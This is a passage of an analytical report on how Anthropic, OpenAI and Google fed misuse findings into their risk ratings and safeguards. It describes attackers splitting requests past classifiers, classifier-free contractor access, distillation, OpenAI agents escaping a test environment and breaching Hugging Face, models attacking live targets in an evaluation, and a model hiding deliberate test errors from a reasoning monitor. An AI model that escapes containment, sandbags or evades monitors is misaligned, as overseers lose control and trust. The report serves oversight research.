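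The February report had described the life sciences company, a product for cleared government users, and exemptions for "a few hundred" other people. At the time, tens of thousands more could use Claude without the classifiers. At least in the public version, the report's assessment of trusted access therefore used a count that left out most of the contractors. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, while Anthropic expected a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

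The setting that switched off the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine the transcripts it had kept. Sonnet 5 flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

This is another search that found nothing, and its value as evidence depends on how many conversations the misuse would have involved. If Anthropic had kept a random half of the transcripts, there would be a 50% chance that a single dangerous conversation was missing. If a person had sought help in forty separate conversations, some of them would almost certainly be in the half that was kept. The review is therefore better evidence against a long project, the kind that worries Anthropic most, than against a brief one. It would be weaker evidence if the missing transcripts all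 came from the same few vendors.

This gap undermines the broader claim that only carefully vetted users could avoid the classifiers. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong about stolen keys, because a person can misuse contractor access without stealing anything. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic now warns investors that its protections against weapons misuse could "fail to operate as intended", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. The failure had already happened, although companies list many possible harms in such filings without saying how likely they are.

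### Questions that look harmless

In February, Anthropic also thought an attacker was unlikely to gain much by asking about seemingly benign topics, because it had designed its classifiers to limit that tactic. The biological cases of 2026 weaken this reasoning, because the classifier let most of the work through in three of the five cases and some of it in the chikungunya case.

Outside biology, the Iranian spyware developer GTG-30006 also got further by dividing up the work than by making open requests. That result doesn't directly apply to biology, because the biological classifiers screen for different content and may handle divided requests better.

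The biological cases also don't refute the assumption, which concerns individuals or small groups with limited resources who want a known weapon. The users in these cases were working scientists. Novices often don't know, as scientists do, which harmless questions add up to something useful, so they might get far less from the same model.

Anthropic had also considered that an attacker might gain a lot from a short session, for example by getting a detailed plan and then carrying it out alone. It had no confident view on this but expected long-term help to matter more. The orthopoxvirus grant application shows how much planning can now fit into one session, but a novice would still have to do the laboratory work.

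These cases better fit the threat model for novel weapons, which concerns expert-backed teams. In February, Anthropic argued that this risk was low mainly because Opus 4.6 couldn't help such teams enough. It listed continued monitoring of the model's abilities as its mitigation and mentioned classifiers only as a possibility. Because Anthropic is no longer confident that its current models are that limited, the February argument doesn't cover them.

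Anthropic now says in its policy that it will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use once a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold. It revised that threshold on 26 May 2026, the same month it found most of the biological cases, but in the policy's change log it says only that the revision better tracks the threat model of concern.

The new threshold is crossed if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. thezvi called this a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would consider only that scenario. The September cases give this worry some support. A virologist who uses Claude to do his usual work faster is not using it in place of a world-leading specialist, so even many such cases might not cross the threshold.

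### No misuse found on the strongest models

Anthropic's September report contains another null result. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models.

Crediting the safeguards requires knowing how many cases to expect without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic found 40 cases on its other models and that people used Fable and Mythos 2 per cent as much over the same period. If all the models had equally strong safeguards, Anthropic would expect 0.8 cases on Fable and Mythos and have a 45 per cent chance of finding none. If people had used them 10 per cent as much, it would expect four cases and have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding none.

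Anthropic has not published the usage figures for this comparison alongside the claim. Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, and thezvi referred to Fable 5's "relatively low adoption rate". Fable 5 was also new in June 2026, so it was available for only part of the nine months the September report covers. These facts make the weaker reading more plausible for now. The same result would be stronger evidence after another year of heavier use.

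The two models also need separate explanations. Most criminals can't use Mythos 5 at all, so an absence of misuse is mainly evidence about its access controls. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its record is better evidence about the classifiers. Access controls failed at least once, in April, when the contractors reached Mythos Preview. Nobody has accused them of an attack, so the incident doesn't contradict the September claim.

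### Copying Claude without its safeguards

The one exception is illicit distillation. It can defeat safeguards that otherwise work, because the questions used to copy a model can look entirely ordinary and the safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

The February chapter on non-novel weapons lists eight ways an attacker might get lasting help from a model, one of them redacted. Two involve stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. None of the seven published ways is distillation, though the redacted one could be. Security against weight theft doesn't prevent distillation, because a customer can still save the answers he has paid for and train another model on them.

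The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model gets measurably better at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology. A transcript can contain many exchanges, but the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba very probably amount to more than 10,000 transcripts. The number of exchanges alone isn't enough to determine whether the resulting model got better at those tasks.

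Anthropic's two defences are to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and to have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shorten and rewrite the comments the model makes between steps of a task. To measure their effect, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed.

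This is the only safeguard discussed here for which Anthropic has measured the effect on the harm itself. It worked least reliably in the field that two of the four threat models cover. A bug weakened the second defence on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic described the protection against deliberate bypass as "not yet highly robust". According to the commentary, the defences applied only to Fable 5 as of the report's coverage date. Anthropic has summarised reasoning by default since Opus 4, also according to the commentary, so the restriction to Fable 5 probably concerns the second defence.

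Anthropic expects that as it makes copying and anonymous access harder, stealing the model weights will become more attractive by comparison. Its current security does not aim to stop states that can combine several unknown software flaws.

### Which ratings moved in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the period up to 15 July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that two of the report's four ratings got worse, though neither went above "low".

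The first was misalignment in high-stakes settings, whose rating rose from "very low" to "low". The main reason was an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in late July, after the coverage date. The institute gave several models internet access with their normal safeguards removed and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

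thezvi agreed with the higher rating and noticed that Anthropic's own argument required it. One of the claims in that chapter is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total can't be lower than one of its parts.

The second was non-novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had rated "very low but not negligible" in February. The commentary calls this change retroactive and attributes it to the discovery that contractors' traffic had run without the classifiers. Anthropic may therefore have been mainly correcting its assessment of the period when the classifiers were off, rather than warning that the danger was greater in August. It disclosed the gap under a policy that requires it to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards.

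The rating for novel weapons stayed at "low", with substantial uncertainty. According to the commentary, automated research and development also "stays" at "low", but Anthropic rated it "very low" in February. If the August rating is "low", three ratings rose, not two.

Anthropic had found most of the biological cases by the coverage date, so it could have used them. The commentary doesn't mention them, but it focuses on cybersecurity, so the omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic's document leaves them out. No source connects the biological cases with a change in any rating.

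The main outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), does not help on this point because it covered only the misalignment chapter. The reviewers worked for the evaluation organisation METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, can request a review of any chapter but had not done so for this report, according to thezvi.

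The next risk report after August's is due under the policy between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. It will be the first that can reflect the whole September threat report.

The table compares the findings with what followed. Only the findings in its last two rows are known to have affected a rating, and they came from an internal discovery and an outside evaluation.

| Finding | Safeguard change | Mention in a formal document | Change in conclusion |
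|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, August 2025 | New classifier and detection method | Cyberattack is outside the four threat models | No cyber rating to change |
| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | Accounts banned, targets notified | Cyberattack is outside the four threat models | No cyber rating to change |
| Attacks through customers' compromised accounts and keys | Move towards 30-day data retention | August 2026 risk report | No known effect on a rating |
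| Conventional weapons cases, 2026 | Classifiers for explosives and weapons development | Conventional weapons are outside the four threat models | No rating to change |
| Biological cases, 2026 | Accounts banned, wider use of trusted access proposed | Not established | None established |
| Illicit distillation | Summarised reasoning, rewritten comments between steps | August 2026 risk report | No known effect on a rating |
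| Contractor traffic without classifiers | Gap closed in April 2026 | August 2026 risk report | Non-novel weapons rating raised |
| Models' attacks on real targets in a UK evaluation | Anthropic still investigating in August 2026 | August 2026 risk report | Misalignment rating raised to "low" |

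## What OpenAI's safeguards and risk assessments did with the findings

OpenAI's formal assessments cover cyberattacks, which Anthropic's risk reports leave out, so a hacking case in one of OpenAI's threat reports could change a risk rating. Most of OpenAI's recent threat reports are about propaganda or fraud, for which it has no such rating.

### Tracked categories and thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025 version) covers three "tracked categories" of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure it and the ability could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause with the tools of about 2021, and must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

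Each category has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. In biology, a High model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

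OpenAI commits not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

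The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. This makes threat reports harder to use, because outsiders can't work out how many failures in real use would be too many.

### Evidence from real use

Findings about misuse could still enter an assessment in several ways. OpenAI calls past deployment "an important source of information about existing risks" for its threat models, though it adds that some new risks may need safeguards before any harm occurs. It also treats capability test results as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse. OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. This is the closest the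 framework comes to a rule for reopening an assessment after release.

An appendix gives examples of evidence that OpenAI could use to judge its safeguards. They include how often monitoring has found jailbreaks in earlier deployments, how quickly human investigators have detected and acted on misuse, and how well identity checks stop a banned user from opening new accounts on a large scale. OpenAI's case studies seldom provide these figures, and OpenAI does not commit to collecting or publishing them.

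The framework also sets no number of cases or amount of harm that would trigger a review. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for major launches but makes no such promise for reviews that follow a misuse investigation. It could therefore reconsider a safeguard because of a threat report without outsiders learning of it.

Legal duties may give some findings a separate role. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU code of practice. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. According to the new document, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so an incident could matter under one without affecting a rating under the other.

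### How persuasion left the framework

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of December 2023 had a category for persuasion, in which a model at the Critical level could persuade almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, while the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) highlights the change concerning mass manipulation.

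OpenAI argued that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where AI content came from. It left persuasion to its usage rules, which forbid political campaigning and lobbying, and to its investigations of misuse. Both pages where OpenAI explains the change link to its February 2025 threat report. For persuasion, then, threat reports replaced a formal assessment instead of supplying evidence for one.

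The threat reports partly support OpenAI's decision. Most of the influence operations it has described reached few people, and those that reached more often relied on accounts that already had followers. Governments also ran propaganda campaigns long before language models existed, so it is hard to call the harm new. But the reported cases involve models with safeguards and operators whom OpenAI caught, so they are weak evidence about what a much more persuasive model could do.

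The argument did not convince thezvi, who agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to respond to AI persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. thezvi also passed on a recommendation from o3, an OpenAI model, that persuasion should return at least as a "research category". OpenAI uses that label for abilities that don't qualify for tracking but could contribute to severe harm, and it commits to developing threat models and measurements for them. OpenAI's evidence on how far propaganda spreads would have been useful for that work.

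### Findings with no threshold to move

The February 2026 threat report contains seven case studies, none of which could have changed a rating. Two concern scams, four concern influence operations, and OpenAI labels the remaining one "virtual targeting". In that case, the users of a few accounts, probably in China, asked ChatGPT for information about people in the US, the locations of federal buildings and advice on face-swapping software. They also wrote emails to state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The emails resembled attempts to win someone's trust before deceiving them, which can be an early stage of hacking, but they fall far short of the automated attacks described in OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

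Even a very successful scam would fall below the framework's threshold. If the "Date Bait" network took $5,000 a day, about 110,000 such networks would have to run for a year to take $200 billion. OpenAI explains that it set the threshold high so that the most serious risks get enough attention, and that its other safeguards deal with many lesser harms. The lack of a rating therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI ignores fraud, but no formal document has to state how much fraud remains after the safeguards are applied.

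Hacking cases are different because they fall within a tracked category. OpenAI published several in February 2024 and October 2025, but they were evidence against a higher rating, since both times OpenAI concluded that its models had given attackers little or no new capability.

### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

In February 2026, four months after the second of those statements, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time: GPT-5.3-Codex, which it built for programming. By then, its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen steeply. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later named the two tests OpenAI had used to assess the High level. One was an internal set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other was CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI has since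 retired both because they became too easy for its models.

OpenAI raised the rating soon after its threat reports had found no new offensive ability. The two are consistent because the reports described what people had done with older models, while the rating concerns what a new model could do. OpenAI was right to raise the rating despite the reassuring reports, because a developer that waited for attackers to demonstrate an ability before rating it would apply safeguards too late.

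The move to Critical took seven months. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

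Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

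Neither of these announcements cites a case of user misuse as evidence for the rating, nor does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release. Direct evidence could hardly have existed, because the public had not yet used Astra. But misuse of earlier models could still have helped OpenAI estimate what laboratory tests measure poorly, such as how many attackers would try to use the model and how soon their victims would notice.

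Other companies' findings could also help. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' comparable models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, published three months before the High rating, described attackers automating most of an espionage campaign with a commercial coding agent. That is directly relevant to whether such agents remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks.

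### The precautionary rating in biology

OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution. It said that in June 2025, as its models approached that threshold, it had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security.

Astra has the same rating, and its system card shows how OpenAI applied precaution in its testing. OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold score that would suggest High ability. It counted refusals as correct answers because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer.

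| Test | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct | Score suggesting High ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only because of the adjustment. That test has 60 questions, so the adjustment counted 16 refusals as correct answers. OpenAI acknowledges that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative and that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. The rating is therefore a decision to keep strong safeguards while the evidence is uncertain.

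Besides these tests, OpenAI relied on red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. It did not cite cases of attempted misuse, which is unsurprising because AI companies do not seem to have published any until September 2026. Such cases are also less necessary for a precautionary rating, which only requires that OpenAI cannot rule out the danger.

Such cases would be more useful for judging OpenAI's safeguards than for setting the rating. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, for example, another company's model received the requests that Claude would refuse, and that company could check its logs to see how many of them its own safeguards had stopped.

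### Which safeguards OpenAI links to a case

OpenAI's clearest response to a named case is to ban the accounts. In the "Date Bait" case, it also banned an API customer. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes its wider system for detecting misuse, which combines classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis. This description is too general to connect with particular investigations.

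The table lists the main safeguards and OpenAI's stated reasons for them. For the three middle rows, the last column reflects the September 2026 launch announcements.

| Safeguard | Main reason OpenAI gives | Named case of user misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Users broke its usage policies | Yes, including "Date Bait" and "False Witness" |
| Stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts | Astra's cyber ability | None |
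| Monitoring across several conversations | Astra's cyber ability | None |
| Trusted access for cyber work | Astra's cyber ability | None |
| Isolation and monitoring of models in training | The attack on Hugging Face | None, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out |

Some of the new protections fit the misuse that OpenAI had found. The Russian-speaking malware developer of October 2025 got help by asking for harmless-looking components one at a time. For Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using information from several conversations and broadened its monitoring of high-risk users. An investigator who had seen the malware case would probably recommend these changes, but red-teamers could have recommended them too, and OpenAI doesn't say where the idea came from.

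The origin of trusted access is clearer, because the system card presents the updated programme as a response to the added risk of a Critical model. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI lists "threat disruption" as one of its layers of cyber protection, alongside trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, so its investigators' work counts as a safeguard in the safety argument. The announcement gives no figures for how well this layer works, such as how many attackers the investigators caught or how long it took them.

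By contrast, OpenAI gives figures for refusals. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers may catch what the model lets through. Astra also improved on earlier models in a more demanding test in the system card, which a model passes only if it withholds harmful help throughout a series of attacks.

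OpenAI does draw on real use for some of its other tests, such as its "Production Benchmarks". For these, it chose conversations that resemble difficult examples from real traffic, especially ones that earlier models had handled badly. The benchmarks cover a range of ordinary safety policies and are separate from the evaluations behind the High and Critical ratings. OpenAI could likewise build repeatable tests from the attackers' methods described in its threat reports.

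### What changed after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. No user had asked them to. OpenAI responded with changes far more visible than any it has linked to its threat reports.

OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems, and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the pause covered some work in which models could run code or use the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that researchers could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements,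 however long that took. The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI also built tests based on the incident. In one, it gave models very hard tasks from ExploitGym and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result doesn't rule out a low rate of attempts, since zero in 100 tests, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. OpenAI later added to the system card that finding no failures in these evaluations does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

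Another test replayed the records of the July attack through the new monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI could replay its own misuse cases this way.

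A replay is an easy test in one respect, because the engineers already know what the attack looked like. A new incident on 20 September tested the monitoring better. The isolation failed again when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, but the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

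Newer models may be harder to monitor than the July agents. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra did this only when instructed, but the result limits how far OpenAI can rely on a successful replay with older agents.

By November, OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and was training its most advanced models without live internet access. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the July incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone.

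### Why one incident had more effect than years of misuse reports

The incident probably wasn't OpenAI's only reason for planning to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to Hugging Face. OpenAI had also written in the framework in April 2025 that it expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical level, and Astra was close to that level by August 2026. OpenAI might therefore have rewritten the framework that summer even if its agents had never left their test environment.

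The training pause is harder to explain without the incident, since OpenAI dates the pause from the attack and says it used the time to fix its training systems. Some of the difference comes from severity. The agents broke into a real company, whereas most of OpenAI's published misuse cases involve propaganda that few people saw or scams that were small by the framework's standards. But severity is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also took seriously the Chinese campaign to frighten dissidents into silence, which did not depend on a large audience either.

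Novelty probably mattered too. OpenAI's threat reports mostly describe people using AI to do familiar things faster, whereas the July attack gave OpenAI a reason to doubt its assumptions about containing its models. Business Today reported that the company realised those assumptions had not been strong enough. A surprising failure should change a risk estimate more than another example of what the developer already expected.

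OpenAI could also stop its own training runs, which removed the danger while they were off. Withdrawing ChatGPT from everyone would be the equivalent response to a scam network, but it would be disproportionate, because banning the network's accounts removes most of the immediate problem. Misuse calls for many small corrections, and OpenAI may have made more of them than it has announced. It says its safety teams use findings from disruptions, and it has good reason not to tell attackers exactly what it changed.

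The framework also made a strong response to the July attack more likely, because the attack matched a danger OpenAI had already listed. OpenAI had included models that could bypass isolation or monitoring among the risks of High cyber ability, since such models could compromise its ability to track every other risk. The framework lists no danger that matches an influence operation, regardless of how many such operations OpenAI finds.

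These explanations work well for propaganda and fraud but less well for hacking, where a user could cause harm that the framework does cover. Suppose ten malware developers each get useful components by splitting up their requests. No single case would be severe or surprising, but together they would be reasonable evidence that a safeguard was not working as expected. The rewritten framework could address this by requiring a review, with a published result, whenever the same method of evasion succeeds in a set number of investigations.

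OpenAI's published cases can't yet show whether it would reconsider a cyber safeguard after a user misused its models. When it described the malware developer in October 2025, it had not yet treated any model as High in cybersecurity, so it had made no formal claim about cyber safeguards that the case could contradict. Since it began making such claims in February 2026, its threat reports have covered scams, the "virtual targeting" case and influence operations, but no hacking campaign. The nearest public example is the group that Google found using OpenAI's Codex alongside other companies' models.

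## What Google's and Microsoft's risk assessments did with the findings

A developer can use evidence of real misuse to choose which tests to run, adjust its safeguards or judge how much risk a model poses. Google has described the first use in more detail than Anthropic or OpenAI have. Early in 2025, its researchers used evidence from thousands of attempts to misuse AI to help decide which parts of a cyberattack they should test models on.

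### From 12,000 attempts to 50 test tasks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) set out to measure which parts of a real attack a model makes easier, since a model's score on a hacking exercise doesn't show this. They thought the main danger was that AI would reduce the work needed for stages that had required months of expert effort and so kept most attackers out.

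Google's assessment began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which its threat intelligence team had catalogued from over 20 countries. Much of this activity came from known hacking groups using Gemini. Some of the examples are plainly criminal, such as automating the theft of data from compromised Gmail accounts. Others are ordinary troubleshooting, such as fixing a character-encoding problem in a file-sharing program, so the total is not a count of attacks.

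The researchers combined the catalogue with Mandiant's records of real breaches and a public database of major incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack that were common, could do severe damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database
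- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

They then divided attacks into seven stages and looked for the stages that take the most time or money. Mandiant's records suggested some candidates, and ten offensive security experts at Google checked them by estimating what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days each stage would take a Google security expert of median skill, without AI, and how much money it would require. Seven of the attacks received estimates from two experts each, and the other six received an estimate from one expert and comments on it from a second.

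Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing the data) | 5 | 17.6% |
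| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares limit how much money a model can save an attacker at each stage. If a model halved the cost of weaponization, an attack with the average shares would cost about 18 per cent less, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2 per cent. But the sample is only 13 attacks, and removing SolarWinds alone lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500.

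Finally, the researchers selected 50 hacking exercises that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The exercises came from the private library of the company Pattern Labs, so a model was unlikely to have seen them in training. For each exercise, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash received a goal, a description of the system and 30 chances to enter a command. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest tasks, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

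Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities" and that AI mainly increased their speed and scale.

### What the misuse data added

The researchers used the misuse data to help choose which types of attack to consider, and the breach records and experts' estimates to identify the stages of an attack that take a lot of resources. They based their conclusion about Gemini on the test results. If the model had solved 40 of the 50 tasks, the same 12,000 misuse attempts would have been compatible with a much more worrying conclusion.

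Choosing tests this way revealed Gemini's greatest strength, which tests of exploitation alone would have missed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often overlooked reconnaissance and evasion. Gemini succeeded in 40 per cent of tests on operational security, which includes avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible, but only about 6 per cent of those on exploitation. With 50 tasks across four groups of skills, though, one more solved task could change a group's result by several percentage points.

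The researchers had also proposed a "cost differential score" to show how much a model changes the economics of an attack. They published success rates and a heatmap of possible savings, but didn't estimate how much cheaper any attack would become. A model that solves an exercise in a minute may save an attacker a week or nothing, depending on what else the attack requires.

Tests based on past misuse can also go out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues planned to keep updating their set of attacks, which they compared to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. The updates matter because the set reflects what attackers asked early models to do. GTG-1002 ran most of an espionage campaign through Claude Code six months after the paper appeared.

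Developers have used the benchmark in formal testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists an uplift test, apparently Google's, with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security. If the test is Google's, data from its threat investigators entered a formal assessment through the test's design.

### Google's thresholds for hacking and manipulation

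Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI, Google gives no number for "severe", so outsiders can't work out how close a series of hacking cases would come to the threshold.

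Google also has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

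Google's formal assessments therefore cover influence operations, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's do not. But most published cases don't match Google's threshold, because it concerns people who interact with the model. In a typical influence operation, the operator asks a model for articles or posts, and other people read them elsewhere. The dating-app studio that Anthropic found is a closer match because Claude itself held the conversations, though the known harm was far from severe in the threshold's sense.

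In May 2026, Google reported that it had not found any material in circulation that influence operators had made with Gemini, and that none of their attempts had produced a breakthrough. This is mildly reassuring about those operators, but it is almost no evidence about how persuasive Gemini would be in a long conversation.

### How past misuse enters a Google safety case

When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google has to assess the remaining risk and support its assessment with a safety case before general release. One factor it may consider is the "historical incidence and severity of related events". Google explains that safeguards have to be stronger if data suggests many people will attempt misuse, and can be weaker if it suggests few will. Threat findings can therefore affect Google's risk conclusion more directly than they can under Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy.

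However, a low number of cases is a poor reason to weaken safeguards unless Google knows what share of misuse it detects. If it finds five serious attempts in a year, the total is about ten if it catches half of them, but about a hundred if it catches one in twenty. The safeguards may also be keeping the number low, in which case weakening them would lead to more attempts. The first model to reach a threshold has no record of misuse at that level, so Google would have to extrapolate from weaker models or other companies' cases.

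Google may also consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If a competitor's model is as capable and easier to misuse, releasing Gemini adds less risk. Google's investigations found that the PROMPTSTEAL malware and the exploit_agent tool could both use models other than Gemini. Such a finding can raise the estimated number of attacks while lowering the share attributed to Gemini. Google would still have to show that the other models are about as useful to an attacker, because finding them on a criminal's server doesn't prove it.

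Under its framework, Google "may" update its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards after release in response to monitoring and incidents. An internal governance body reviews any material change to a safety case. The framework doesn't specify how many incidents would require an update, and it doesn't commit Google to publishing one. It also doesn't name Google's threat intelligence team.

In version 3.1, Google strengthened its recommended security against the theft of model weights at all three misuse thresholds, to guard against insiders and non-state attackers. In the list of changes, Google doesn't connect this with any investigation.

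### The conclusions about Gemini 4 Argon

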